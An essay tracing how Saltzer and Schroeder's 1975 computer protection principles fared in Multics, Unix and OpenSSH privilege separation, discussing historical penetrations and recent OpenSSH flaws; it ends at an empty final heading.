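# How the 1975 computer protection principles fared across fifty years of platforms

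## The eight principles and what it means for one to last

Computer protection is the part of computer security that controls what running programs may do with stored information. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out eight principles for designing it. A principle is general design advice that names no particular hardware or software, whereas a mechanism puts that advice into practice on one platform. Most of the computers that Saltzer and Schroeder described are now obsolete, but lecturers still teach their principles. This is the least demanding way for a principle to last, since lecturers can teach advice that no engineer follows.

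### Many users, one machine

Computers were expensive in 1975, so many people shared each one, and they did not all have the same authority over what it stored. Saltzer and Schroeder's first example is an airline's reservation system. A reservation agent might book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent might also print the list of everyone on a flight. The airline may want to keep that list from reservation agents so that police requests for it go to the right level of management. In their other example, a warehouse's stock reports also reveal how well the manager is doing the job, and the manager has some claim to privacy even from colleagues. Locking the computer room does not help in such cases, because the person to guard against may be a legitimate user.

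Many of the most widely used commercial systems of the time could not stop a determined user from reading everything on the machine. Penetration exercises against a large number of general-purpose systems had all succeeded.

Security is hard to achieve partly because it is a negative goal. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) illustrate this in a textbook with two users, Alice and Lucifer. A designer can check whether Alice can read a file by asking her to try, and she will complain if she can't. To establish that Lucifer can't read it, the designer has to block every route to the file, and Lucifer has no reason to report one that stays open. Nobody in 1975 had a method for building a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder instead offered principles, drawn from experience, that would make flaws fewer and less serious.

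Their basic picture of protection is a wall around each object, with a guarded door. The guard matches something he knows against something the visitor has. The guard can have an access control list, which specifies who may use the object and how. Alternatively, the visitor can have a capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies the object and proves that its holder may use it. The guard then checks the ticket and need not know who the visitor is.

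### The eight principles and their reasons

*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the protection design small and simple. This is good advice for any part of a system, but Saltzer and Schroeder had a special reason for applying it to protection. Programming errors can open unwanted access paths, and normal use doesn't reveal them because ordinary users don't attempt improper access. Finding such errors requires reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, which is feasible only if the design is small.

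*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless something explicitly permits it. In a large system, designers will give some objects too little thought, and it is safer if those end up closed. An error in a mechanism that grants permission is also easier to detect, because it tends to shut out a legitimate user, who quickly notices and complains. An error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let in someone unauthorized, who doesn't complain, so it can go unnoticed for as long as the system runs.

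Under *complete mediation*, the system checks every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of the common shortcut of reusing the result of an earlier check. If a file's owner has withdrawn a colleague's permission since that check, the colleague can still open the file.

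*Open design* means that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than a whole design, and not on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. In any case, nobody can realistically keep the design of a widely distributed system secret.

Open design was the only principle whose critics got a footnote. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that people used to military security generally accepted that a mechanism should not rely on ignorance, but some would still keep the design secret because secrecy makes an attack harder and, especially, increases the risk of detection. Both sides want a mechanism that stays secure even if attackers know the design. They disagree about whether the added protection of secrecy outweighs the loss of reviews. Saltzer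 and Kaashoek later argued firmly for openness, writing that secret designs have almost always turned out to be flawed, though they added that publishing a design doesn't help unless the right people examine it. Their example is an early Wi-Fi encryption standard, whose committee was open in principle but charged members a substantial fee that apparently kept security researchers away. Smith (2012) points out that even the US National Security Agency, which resisted open cipher designs for decades, now protects classified information with a cipher that came out of a public process.

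*Separation of privilege* means that a computer system gives access only when two or more independent conditions hold. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys. Once the box is locked, different people or organisations can keep the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. They also cite the rule that two people must both give the correct command before a nuclear weapon fires.

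Separation of privilege is easily confused with privilege separation, a technique in which programmers split one program into parts with different permissions. A mail server, for instance, might have one part that reads messages from the internet and can do little else, and a small second part that can write to users' mailboxes. No access in this design needs two keys, so an attacker who takes over the second part can write to the mailboxes, whereas a thief with the customer's key to a safe-deposit box still needs the bank's key to open it. Privilege separation is an application of *least privilege*, the principle that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs.

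Saltzer and Schroeder support least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact in unintended ways, and the number to audit when someone has misused a privilege. The military's "need-to-know" rule applies the same idea to people.

*Least common mechanism* means that designers should minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Any shared component, especially one with shared variables, could leak information from one user to another. It also has to satisfy every user, which is presumably harder than satisfying a few. So if a new function could go either in the supervisor (the privileged program that runs the machine for everybody) or in a library that each user runs separately, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the library. A user who distrusts the function can then replace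 it or do without it.

The last of the eight is *psychological acceptability*. Protection has to be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly, and it should match how they already think about their goals. A user who must translate "my assistant may add grades but not change them" into a very different notation will make mistakes.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than laws. If part of a design breaks one, that may signal trouble, and the designer should review that part to make sure any trouble is accounted for or unimportant.

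### Where the ideas came from

Saltzer and Schroeder claimed very little originality. In his acceptance speech, *2010 National Computer System Security Award*, Saltzer (2010) recalled that he needed class notes on security for a computer systems course he was teaching. He and Schroeder wrote down everything they could think of, much of it learned on Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT helped to build. They then organised the material around a handful of principles, most of which were "ancient wisdom" or other people's suggestions. He said the two of them had only collected the ideas and given them "catchy labels".

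The 1975 paper names some of the other people behind the principles. Ted Glaser, a senior designer on Multics, suggested fail-safe defaults in 1965. Roger Needham of Cambridge University pointed out in 1973 that the two-key idea applied to computers. The paper cites a 1974 article by Gerald Popek for least common mechanism.

The idea of open design goes back at least to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote on military ciphers, argued that a cipher system must not need secrecy and should remain secure if the enemy captured it. Saltzer credited Kerckhoffs in the speech, but the 1975 passage on open design cites only a 1964 report by Paul Baran on communications networks. The likely reason is in another footnote on the original journal page, reproduced in Levchenko's university lecture *Principles* (2017). When an idea came from outside computing, Saltzer and Schroeder tried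 to credit whoever first saw its use for protecting computers, not its inventor.

Several of the principles had already moved between technologies before 1975, having come from bank vaults, telegraph ciphers and the handling of secret papers. This is some evidence that they do not depend on any one platform. It is weaker than it might seem, because the 1975 paper drew on advice that had survived, and nobody kept a list of the advice that hadn't.

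### The reference monitor

Three years before the tutorial, a panel chaired by Glaser worked out what a trustworthy access control mechanism would require. The panel was advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and so needed to defend the machine against its own users. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the panel's answer, the reference monitor. This part of the system checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. In the study's second volume, Anderson traced the idea to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning.

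Anderson set three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with the monitor, because a guard whom an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system always invokes it. If some programs run with the checks switched off, those programs have become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small.
- It is small enough to analyse and test completely. Otherwise no one can know that it works in every case.

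Always invoking the monitor is complete mediation under another name, and keeping it small is economy of mechanism.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the reference monitor, but also the processor and the program that checks passwords. Saltzer and Kaashoek advise identifying these components, keeping them few and isolating them from the rest of the system.

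Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the guard, then the guard consisted of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely. Several penetration exercises against GCOS III had succeeded.

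The break-ins are limited evidence for the principles, because the diagnosis came afterward. Anderson also thought that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system, and knew of no attacking team that had ever failed. If every system breaks a rule and every system falls, the record can't establish whether breaking the rule made the difference. Anderson does describe a plausible way it could have. In most systems, an operating-system routine with unrestricted access to memory could not identify the program that had called it, so it had no good way to check whether the request was proper, and a malicious user could exploit that.

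### Still taught, still followed, still predictive

A principle can be durable in at least three senses. People may still teach it, designers may still follow it, or breaking it may still predict where systems fail. A principle can be durable in one of these senses but not in the others.

The eight principles are clearly still taught, though unevenly. Levchenko showed the 1975 page to a computer security class more than forty years after it appeared, and Bishop's textbook *Computer Security Art and Science* (2018) begins its chapter on design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's eight. When Smith reviewed twelve security textbooks from the previous decade, nearly all of them recognised least privilege, but few set out specific principles systematically. Citations are also a poor measure of how many people have read the paper. The blog Shostack + Friends (2010) repeats its reputation as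 one of the most cited and least read in the field, and the blog's author admits to citing it unread.

Smith judged that five of the eight principles were thriving in 2012 but that the security community had ignored or abandoned economy of mechanism, complete mediation and psychological acceptability. Companies sell new versions by adding features, so there is no real market for simplicity. Networks divide the decision about what to let in among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to make it alone. Passwords fall short of psychological acceptability because users are at best resigned to them. This is one experienced teacher's reading of the field, not a count of systems, but the reasons are specific enough to check. Even among the five surviving principles, least common mechanism depends partly on computers staying cheap. Smith thought that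 people often practised it "by default, not intention", because computers had become so cheap that sharing them no longer saved money.

Smith also calls complete mediation "sensible but obsolete", and here I think — or rather, here the argument moves too fast.

Few systems check every access, but the unchecked accesses may still be where attackers get in. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings about where trouble is likely, so the test of a principle is whether systems that ignore it fare worse. A principle could easily pass that test even if hardly anyone follows it, while one that nearly everyone follows could fail if the few systems that ignored it did just as well.

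Prediction is also the hardest of the three to establish. With eight broad principles to choose from, an investigator can nearly always find one that the designers of a broken system had violated. Better evidence would be a reviewer who pointed out the violation before the attack, or two similar systems, only one of which violated the principle. Saltzer said in the 2010 speech that few deployed systems seemed to offer much security after 35 years of research, and blamed the speed at which new technology creates new holes. Such a general assessment is equally consistent with designers ignoring good advice and with designers following advice that did not help much. Telling the two apart requires cases where it is clear both what the designers did and how the attackers got in.

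## Multics, the system the principles came from

Multics is one of the few early systems with a clear record of both what the designers did and how attackers got in. The designers published the rules they were trying to follow, and an Air Force team published an account of breaking them. MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began work on the system in 1965. According to *Multics timeline 1965-2014*, a history that former developers maintain, the three organizations wanted to build a prototype "computer utility", which would supply computing much as a telephone company supplies calls. A utility's customers may compete with one another, so protection was a requirement from the start.

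### One access, from request to check

A file in Multics was also a piece of memory, called a segment, and a program read the file by referring to addresses inside it. The processor could therefore check file access the same way it checked memory access, one reference at a time.

Each segment had an access control list, the lasting record of who could use it, which Multics kept in the directory containing the segment. Looking up that list at every reference would have been slow, so the processor used descriptors. A descriptor was a table entry that gave a segment's location and a few bits for permission to read, write or execute it. Each user's running program had its own descriptors.

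*Thirty Years Later* (2002) reprints Karger and Schell's 1974 study of Multics with their commentary. In its example, a user named Jones has permission to read the segment ALPHA. When Jones logs in, the supervisor checks his password and records his name where his own programs can't alter it. The first time one of his programs refers to ALPHA, the program has no usable descriptor for it, so the processor interrupts the program and hands control to the supervisor. The supervisor looks up the recorded name in ALPHA's access control list, finds that Jones may read but not write, and fills in a descriptor with only the read bit set. The program then resumes. The processor checks the descriptor on this reference and every later one, and refuses any attempt to write to ALPHA.

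A descriptor stores the result of an earlier access check, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. If ALPHA's owner removed Jones from the list while Jones's program was still running, the existing descriptor would still allow him access. To prevent this, the supervisor put a fault marker in every active descriptor for a segment whenever anyone changed the segment's list. The next reference by any user then caused another interruption, and the supervisor read the list again. Jones would therefore lose access at once, even with the file already open.

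None of this would help if Jones could rewrite the descriptors himself. Multics therefore had eight levels of privilege, or rings. Ring 0, the most privileged, held the core of the supervisor, and ordinary programs ran in ring 4. A program in an outer ring could enter an inner one only through a gate, a segment with fixed entry points, and the system had to check whatever the program passed in. The first Multics computer, the GE 645, had no hardware for rings, so the supervisor imitated them by keeping a separate table of descriptors for each ring and switching tables at every crossing. The 645's successor, the Honeywell 6180, had rings in hardware.

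In 1974 Saltzer listed five principles behind this design: fail-safe defaults, complete mediation, open design, least privilege and psychological acceptability. The eight principles of 1975 were these five plus economy of mechanism, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. Multics already came close to meeting two of the conditions for a reference monitor, since the descriptor hardware acted on every reference and the rings kept users from tampering with the protection mechanism. But the supervisor was far too big to verify.

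### The Air Force breaks in

The Air Force wanted a Multics machine at the Pentagon that people with Secret and Top Secret clearances could use at the same time. It proposed a project to strengthen the system's security, but Honeywell, which had bought General Electric's computer business, replied that Multics was already secure enough. Karger and Schell, then Air Force officers, set out to provide evidence that it wasn't. They had a reason to want to find flaws, but because an attack in a penetration test either works or fails, their motive matters less than it would in most research.

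The study took less than half of one person's time. Karger and Schell planned to find one flaw each in hardware, software and operating procedures. They rehearsed each attack on an Air Force machine and then used it at MIT, trying to escape notice as a spy would. They had no privileged accounts at MIT, but any user there could read the system's source code.

To test the hardware, they wrote a program that tried a sensitive or forbidden operation about once a minute, and ran it for 1,100 hours over a year. No component failed. But while experimenting with the program, they found a rare sequence of instructions that made the processor skip the permission check. Honeywell told them informally that the error had come from a modification to MIT's machine, which engineers then repeated at every other site.

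They also found three software flaws, each caused by a failure to follow one of the designers' own rules. The supervisor had to check every address that a user's program passed to it, but one unusual kind of pointer changed each time the processor followed it, so the supervisor could check one location and then write to another. Another rule confined "master mode", in which the 645 suspended its access checks, to ring 0. Crossing rings was slow, so the designers had moved one master-mode program out to the users' ring, where a user could make it run privileged instructions. The third flaw involved a register that users originally couldn't change, a restriction that much of the code in ring 0 relied on. The designers later unlocked the register to make some programming languages easier to support, but they never finished auditing the code that depended on the restriction.

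This is better evidence for the principles than the break-ins at GCOS III, because Karger and Schell used the rules to decide where to look. They reasoned that master-mode code in the users' ring violated a basic rule of the design, examined the program concerned and found a way to exploit it. They also guessed correctly that an audit of so much code must have missed something. They estimated that each of these two flaws took half an hour to identify, compared with 60 hours for the hardware flaw. However, both men knew Multics well from working on it at MIT. They also reported only the violations that led to flaws, so we can't tell how many harmless ones they passed over.

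Once inside, the team could alter the supervisor's record of who they were and act as any user, including the system administrator. Changing names did not cut their program off from tables it needed at all times, as they had feared, because the supervisor never refreshed the descriptors for those tables and permissions granted under the old name stayed in force. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, Van Vleck, who had written the code that scrambled the passwords, recalls a meeting at which the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper. All the attacks together took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time.

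The 6180's new hardware fixed every flaw Karger and Schell had reported on the 645, but the move to it introduced others. One involved a gate meant only for administrators. On the 645, the supervisor had kept two descriptors for the gate in separate tables. One reflected the access control list and turned ordinary users away, while the other, created at start-up, was valid only in ring 0. When programmers merged the tables for the 6180, ordinary users could reach the start-up descriptor too, and it let them in. The processor still checked every reference, as complete mediation requires, but it checked against a permission that should not have been there. Karger and Schell exploited the flaw less than five working hours after spotting it. In September 1973 they demonstrated it by sending an illegal message to the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell took until March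 1974 to identify the cause.

Karger and Schell also tested whether they could get a trap door, a hidden way in, into the product itself. They planted a harmless version in the 6180 software on the development machine at MIT, and Honeywell distributed it to customers, including the Pentagon. Changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Van Vleck writes that no back door was ever found in a 6180, but Karger and Schell's account is more reliable here because they planted this one and confirmed that it reached the Pentagon.

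Recompiling the whole system from source code might not have removed such a trap door. Karger and Schell pointed out that an attacker could alter the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that it reinserted the trap door every time, including into new versions of itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built a compiler that did this. The trusted computing base therefore includes the tools that built the system and the people who delivered it, and run-time checks cannot make up for a corrupt supplier.

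Even so, Karger and Schell judged Multics significantly better than its contemporaries. They thought the Pentagon could use it, with improvements, if every user had at least a Secret clearance, but that it would need to be rebuilt around a core small enough to verify before it could withstand hostile users. Honeywell added labels marking each segment's classification to the standard product, and in 1985 Multics became the first system to earn a B2 security rating from the US government.

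### Halving the supervisor

A project to design that core began in 1974. Schroeder, Clark and Saltzer (1977), in *The Multics Kernel Design Project*, started from a supervisor of some 54,000 lines, any line of which could in principle compromise security. Perhaps a hundred or more programmers had worked on it, and an auditor would have to understand all of it. Schroeder and Saltzer, who had written the 1975 tutorial, were now trying to apply its principle of economy of mechanism to a system already in use.

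*Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) defined the kernel broadly, as every program that implemented or affected access control of any kind. The kernel therefore came to 54,000 lines, with 44,000 in ring 0 and another 10,000 that handled logins and accounting. The team identified six ways to reduce the total.

| Change | Lines saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
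| Move the linker, which connects programs as they run, out of the kernel | 2,000 | Trial version |
| Move part of the handling of file names out | 1,000 | Trial version |
| Move most of the login and accounting code out | 9,000 | Trial version |
| Move most of the network code out | 6,000 | Estimate |
| Do part of the start-up work in an ordinary user program | 2,000 | Estimate |
| Rewrite assembly language in PL/I, a higher-level language | 8,000 | Estimate from a partial rewrite |
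| **Total** | **28,000** | |

Subtracting the 28,000 lines leaves 26,000, although Schroeder and colleagues give about 30,000 in their conclusion. Trial versions support only 12,000 lines of the reduction. Rewriting code in PL/I would have given auditors less to read without removing any functions, but the rewritten code would have needed more than twice as many machine instructions.

The line counts understate some of the other savings. Removing the linker from the kernel eliminated 11% of the points where a user's program could enter it. The code for file names shrank to a quarter of its size when it was moved out, because most of its complexity had come from being in the kernel. Under the old design, each new network would have needed its own handler in ring 0, whereas under the new design the kernel would barely grow.

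Much of the remaining complexity came from features that users liked. Access to a Multics file depended only on that file's own list, not on the lists of the directories above it. This was simple to explain, and years of experiment had shown that it reduced mistakes. But it meant that a user could be entitled to reach a file through directories whose contents the user was not allowed to see. To move the search for file names out of the kernel without revealing those contents, the designers had the kernel return a plausible identifier for any name in a forbidden directory, even a name that did not exist. The user learned only at the end that access was refused, and could not tell which of the directories were real. Psychological acceptability conflicted with economy of mechanism here, and Schroeder and colleagues called the right balance an open problem.

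While some programmers worked out how to make the Multics kernel smaller, others were adding to it. Between September 1973 and early 1977, ring 0 and the next ring out almost doubled in size in the standard product, mainly because of better error handling and partly because of new functions. Halving the kernel after that growth would have returned it to about its 1973 size.

The project never built the new kernel. According to Karger and Schell, Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the Air Force's computer security work in August 1976. Schroeder and colleagues say the kernel project was suspended that October. Karger and Schell give no reason for the order. They describe the work as successful, inexpensive by military standards and widely supported by agencies in the Army, Navy and Air Force, though they took part in it and so were not neutral. The trial versions had shown no serious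 loss of speed, so poor performance was probably not the reason. Nobody found out whether auditors could have verified the smaller kernel or whether it would have survived another attack.

### Why Unix displaced it

Multics had lost Bell Labs, one of its three founding partners, long before this. In its history of Unix, Bell Labs says it withdrew in 1969 because the joint effort had not produced an economically useful system. But Brinkhoff (2022), in *Interesting commentary on Unix from Multicians*, relays a remark by Fernando Corbató, who led the project at MIT, that Bell Labs left "three-quarters of the way through the race". Some of the Bell Labs researchers then started Unix on much smaller hardware, since management kept declining to buy them a large machine. Dennis Ritchie, one of Unix's creators, recalled in Bell Labs' history that one worry was ending up with another expensive Multics.

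Multics was expensive. The GE 645 it ran on cost millions of dollars and took up as much space as an average house. Shapiro (2004), in *Extracting the Lessons of Multics*, argues that economics doomed the system. By the time Honeywell announced it as a product in 1973, integrated circuits were making computers cheap enough for a single department to own one, and sharing a mainframe was going out of fashion. Multics also depended on segments and rings in hardware. The industry was settling on designs that had neither, so Multics couldn't move to the cheaper machines. Unix arrived at a better time and could use them. Honeywell sold dozens of Multics systems before cancelling the product in 1985, and the last one, at a Canadian defence site in Halifax, shut down in October 2000.

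Karger and Schell complain in their 2002 commentary that major vendors' mainstream products largely ignored security techniques that researchers had already shown to work. By then, teams had built kernels to the US government's highest security standard for the VAX, a popular minicomputer, and for the x86 processors in ordinary PCs. Vendors said that customers would not pay for such security, while customers said that nobody had offered it in a mainstream product. Multics sales don't show who was right, because anyone who wanted its security had to buy the mainframe as well.

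Shapiro's explanation is convincing for the 1970s, when the cheapest processors could not support even basic protection. It works less well for later decades. The x86 processors had segments, as Karger and Schell point out, but almost no operating system used them. Customers had already paid for the segments, so price can't explain why they went unused. Compatibility probably can, since, as Shapiro himself mentions, by 2004 the world depended on a great deal of insecure software that would be difficult to replace. The weaker designs may have become established because the hardware was cheap, then stayed because of the software people had written for them.

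### What vanished and what came back

Segments and the eight rings largely disappeared. Most systems used only two levels of privilege, one for the kernel and one for everything else, and divided memory into fixed-size pages. Shapiro doesn't regard this as a loss, because later research systems reached a similar level of security with just two privilege levels and pages. The processor still checks every memory reference against stored permission bits, as complete mediation requires, but the bits now belong to pages instead of segments.

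Virtual memory and the hierarchical file system, in which directories can contain other directories, reappeared on the VAX. The 645 also had a small, fast memory for recent address translations, and almost every processor with virtual memory now has something similar.

Protection against buffer overflows took longer to return. An overflow happens when a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data, and an attacker can often use it to insert their own instructions. Karger and Schell found essentially no overflows in the published history of Multics security problems. Text in PL/I had a maximum length, which compiled programs did not exceed, and the hardware would not execute a segment marked as data. In C, the language of Unix, programmers had to keep track of lengths themselves. In 2002, Karger and Schell complained that many operating systems had only just begun to stop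 programs from executing data.

Unix inherited a good deal from Multics, including much of its command language. But it left out the rings, and its kernel exempted one account, the superuser, from the ordinary permission checks.

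## From the Unix superuser to OpenSSH: least privilege inside one program

Ritchie and Thompson's 1978 revision of *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* describes how Unix gives each user an identification number and marks each file with its owner's number and nine permission bits. The bits separately allow reading, writing and executing for the owner, the owner's group and everyone else. When a program requests a file, the kernel works out which of these three classes the program's user belongs to and checks the matching bits. If the user is the superuser, whose account is usually named root, the kernel grants the request regardless of the bits.

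In *On the Security of UNIX*, Ritchie (1977) admitted that Unix had not been developed with security realistically in mind, and called the superuser a "blemish on any protection scheme". Nearly every command had also traditionally created files that anyone on the machine could read and write, which violated the principle of fail-safe defaults, though by 1977 each site could change this.

### Programs with their owner's rights

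Permission bits alone can't express a rule such as "players may change the score file, but only by playing the game". Unix handles this with one more bit, set-user-ID. The Bell Labs patent on it, *Protection of data file contents*, names Ritchie (1979) as the inventor. A program with this bit on runs with the rights of the program file's owner rather than those of the person who started it. The game can then update the scores, but players can't change them with other programs.

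This serves least privilege well when the owner is an ordinary user. When the owner is root, a program that needs one special permission gets all of them. An early version of the mail command ran as root so that it could deliver to people who had closed their directories to others. It only needed to add text to mailboxes, but as root it could write to any file on the machine. Ritchie described how a user could create a link that looked like a mailbox but led to the system's password file, then mail it a line that allowed a login as the superuser.

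Programs often failed to give up such rights correctly when they no longer needed them. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean, 2002) compared Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD and found that the system calls for changing user IDs were badly designed, poorly documented and widely misused.

Administrators can limit the use of root's power with sudo, a program that checks which users may run which commands as root. Fewer people then need the root password, but an approved command still runs with all of root's privileges. The chapter *Design Principles* in the first edition of Bishop's textbook gives the example of staff who make backups as root and can therefore also delete files. Sudo is itself a set-user-ID program owned by root, so a mistake in it can expose the whole machine. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) noted that an all-powerful user violates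 Saltzer and Schroeder's principles but makes administration easier. That convenience is probably a large part of why root has lasted.

### Permission checked only at opening

A Unix program has to open a file before using it. When it does, the kernel checks the permission bits and gives the program a file descriptor, a small number that the program presents whenever it reads or writes. The kernel doesn't check the bits again. In Multics, Jones lost access to ALPHA as soon as its owner took him off the list, but on Unix he could have kept using the file for as long as his program had it open.

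*Design Principles* treats this as a violation of complete mediation. Bernstein (1989), in *Enforcing Permissions*, complained that users had no way to close a hole that someone was already using, and proposed a system call that would recheck files already open. When somebody reported the behaviour to the Linux kernel developers as a security problem twenty years later, Wagner (2009) replied that it was "Unix working as designed". Continued read access does limited harm to the file's existing contents, because Jones could have copied them while he was still entitled to. The harm is greater if he can write to the file or read what the owner adds later.

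A file descriptor is the nearest thing in traditional Unix to a capability, since whoever holds it can use the file. One program can pass a descriptor to another that could not have opened the file itself. The OpenSSH redesign made good use of this.

### Splitting the login server

OpenSSH is the standard program for logging in to a Unix machine over a network. Its server has to accept data from people before it has verified who they are, and it needs root to start a process under a user's identity once they have logged in. Until 2002 the server kept root throughout every connection, so one exploitable programming error could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

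Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, explained how they divided it. For each connection, a process called the monitor keeps root and starts a second process that gives it up. The second process switches to a user ID that nothing else uses, and the only part of the file system it can see is an empty directory where it can't create files. It handles all the network data and must ask the monitor for anything that requires privilege. A login with a password then takes five steps:

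1. The user's machine and the unprivileged process agree on an encryption key. The process may ask the monitor once for suitable numbers from a system file and once for a signature that proves the server's identity. The monitor doesn't reveal the private key behind the signature.
2. The process asks whether the user's name is valid. The monitor accepts no other request at this stage.
3. The process passes on the password, and the monitor checks it. A hijacked process can't get in by announcing that the login succeeded, because the monitor relies on its own result.
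4. The process can't turn itself into the logged-in user, since it lacks root. It therefore hands the monitor the state of the connection, including the encryption keys and any half-processed data, and exits.
5. The monitor starts a new process, which takes on the user's identity and unpacks that state. The monitor leaves the unpacking to the new process so that corrupted data can't harm the monitor.

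If a request arrives out of order, the monitor shuts down. Few requests remain after login. One is for a terminal, which the monitor opens as root before passing the file descriptor to the unprivileged process.

The redesign changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added some 3,000. Logins did not take noticeably longer. Of the lines that Provos and colleagues counted, including outside libraries, 8,391 (32%) still ran with privilege. For OpenSSH's own code, the share was 25%. A description that Mueller (2002) quoted on a mailing list gave a lower figure, with about 2,500 of 27,000 lines still running as root.

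Provos and colleagues estimated from their own count that two thirds of future errors would give an attacker no extra privileges. This estimate assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code, so the flaws people found are more informative. Of the five flaws the paper discusses, three would have given root access to someone who had not logged in: an integer overflow in the handling of network packets, an error in the zlib compression library, and an error in challenge-response logins. The other two, in the code for channels and for Kerberos tickets, would have given root access to a logged-in user. Splitting the program would have contained all five, including the zlib error, which no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found.

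The challenge-response flaw is better evidence for privilege separation than attacks its designers already knew about, because it came to light after the separation was in place. In June 2002 Theo de Raadt, who led the project, warned of a serious flaw without giving details, but said that nobody could exploit it on a server running with privilege separation (quoted in Solar Designer 2002).

### Harm without root

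Some security specialists were less impressed. Zalewski (2002) argued that an intruder inside the system is a serious problem under any user ID, since they can look for kernel bugs or attack other machines from there. He expected the split to help mainly people who neglected their patches. Almeida (2002) added that the intruder could reach an internal network or other machines that trusted the server. Provos and colleagues conceded that their design could not prevent such network connections and suggested adding a sandbox.

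*Structuring Protocol Implementations to Protect Sensitive Data* (Marchenko and Karp, 2010) showed that an attacker who controls the unprivileged process might not need to break out of it to do harm. The process helps to negotiate the encryption key, so it has a copy. An attacker who can also intercept the user's traffic can read the password and everything after it, and can insert commands. The attacker can also have the monitor sign data of the attacker's choosing, then use the signature to impersonate the server to somebody else, even though the private key never leaves the monitor.

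The disagreement is about what counts as a privilege. OpenSSH's designers had separated the code that needed root from the code that didn't. Marchenko and Karp built a version that also separated the code that negotiates the session key from the code that later handles strangers' input. Both divisions are consistent with least privilege, which doesn't specify where to divide a program. MIT's 2024 lecture notes on OpenSSH list finding a good plan first among the reasons privilege separation is difficult.

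### A flaw on the privileged side

In *regreSSHion* (2024), the security company Qualys reported a flaw that the split did not contain. By default, a client had 120 seconds to log in. When the time ran out, an alarm interrupted the server, whatever it was doing, and made it write a log entry. On most Linux systems, writing the entry could involve allocating memory. If the server was already allocating memory when the alarm struck, its records of what was free could be inconsistent, and an attacker who had prepared for this could run their own instructions. This happened in the privileged code, which had no sandbox, so the instructions ran as root.

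Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average, or three to four hours, to hit the right moment on a 32-bit Debian system. It also had to guess where a system library sat in memory and was right only half the time, so getting root took six to eight hours on average. Qualys had not finished a version of the attack for 64-bit machines when it published.

Mark Dowd had reported this flaw in 2006 and the developers had fixed it, but in October 2020 they accidentally removed the safeguard while revising the logging code. Qualys also exploited the original flaw in version 3.4, on the first Debian release with privilege separation on by default. The flaw was therefore already in OpenSSH when Provos and colleagues published their five successes, so that record looks better than it was.

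Qualys triggered the flaw by sending a public key at the last moment. The unprivileged process parsed the key and passed it to the privileged process, which parsed it again. The split had reduced the amount of privileged code, but the remaining privileged code still had to interpret data from unauthenticated users. Qualys still praised the design as a model and called the flaw a single slip in a nearly flawless program.

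### Rebuilding the split

In version 10.0, released in April 2025, OpenSSH's developers strengthened these boundaries by moving the login code into a separate program, sshd-auth (OpenSSH, 2025). An attacker who takes over the login process no longer finds the code for the rest of the connection in that process's memory.

OpenSSH 10.4, released in July 2026, checks the connection state more strictly when one process hands it to another (OpenSSH, 2026). If the sandbox fails to start on Linux, the server now stops, whereas it used to log the error and carry on. This change is consistent with the principle of fail-safe defaults. The developers also rewrote much of the code that manages settings so that they pass between the processes more exactly, which broke some option names.

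The developers repaired the names in version 10.5, released that August (OpenSSH, 2026). This version checks that a key's type is acceptable before parsing the key, so a stranger can reach less of the parsing code. When a client asks the server to prove that it holds its host keys, the server now signs at most once with each key. This restricts a signing service of the same general kind as the one Marchenko and Karp had abused, though one signature can be enough for an impersonation. The developers were also releasing fixes faster. AI tools were finding many bugs, and other researchers sometimes found the same ones independently, which suggested that attackers could too.

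No such boundary could have stopped a flaw that emerged in November 2026. Some Linux systems use a C library called musl, which returned a special marker when it could not process a password. Unix uses the same marker for accounts that accept no password at all, so a password that was too long could produce a match, and the server let the person in. Özgün Kültekin, who found the flaw with the help of AI agents, traces it to 2016 in *sshole* (2026). OpenSSH's developers considered the root cause to be outside their program, according to the announcement reproduced in Hansteen's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (2026), but they issued a workaround the day after hearing of the flaw. In the 2003 design, the monitor checks passwords. Because the monitor itself accepted a wrong password, the attacker did not need to hijack the unprivileged process.

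### What stayed the same

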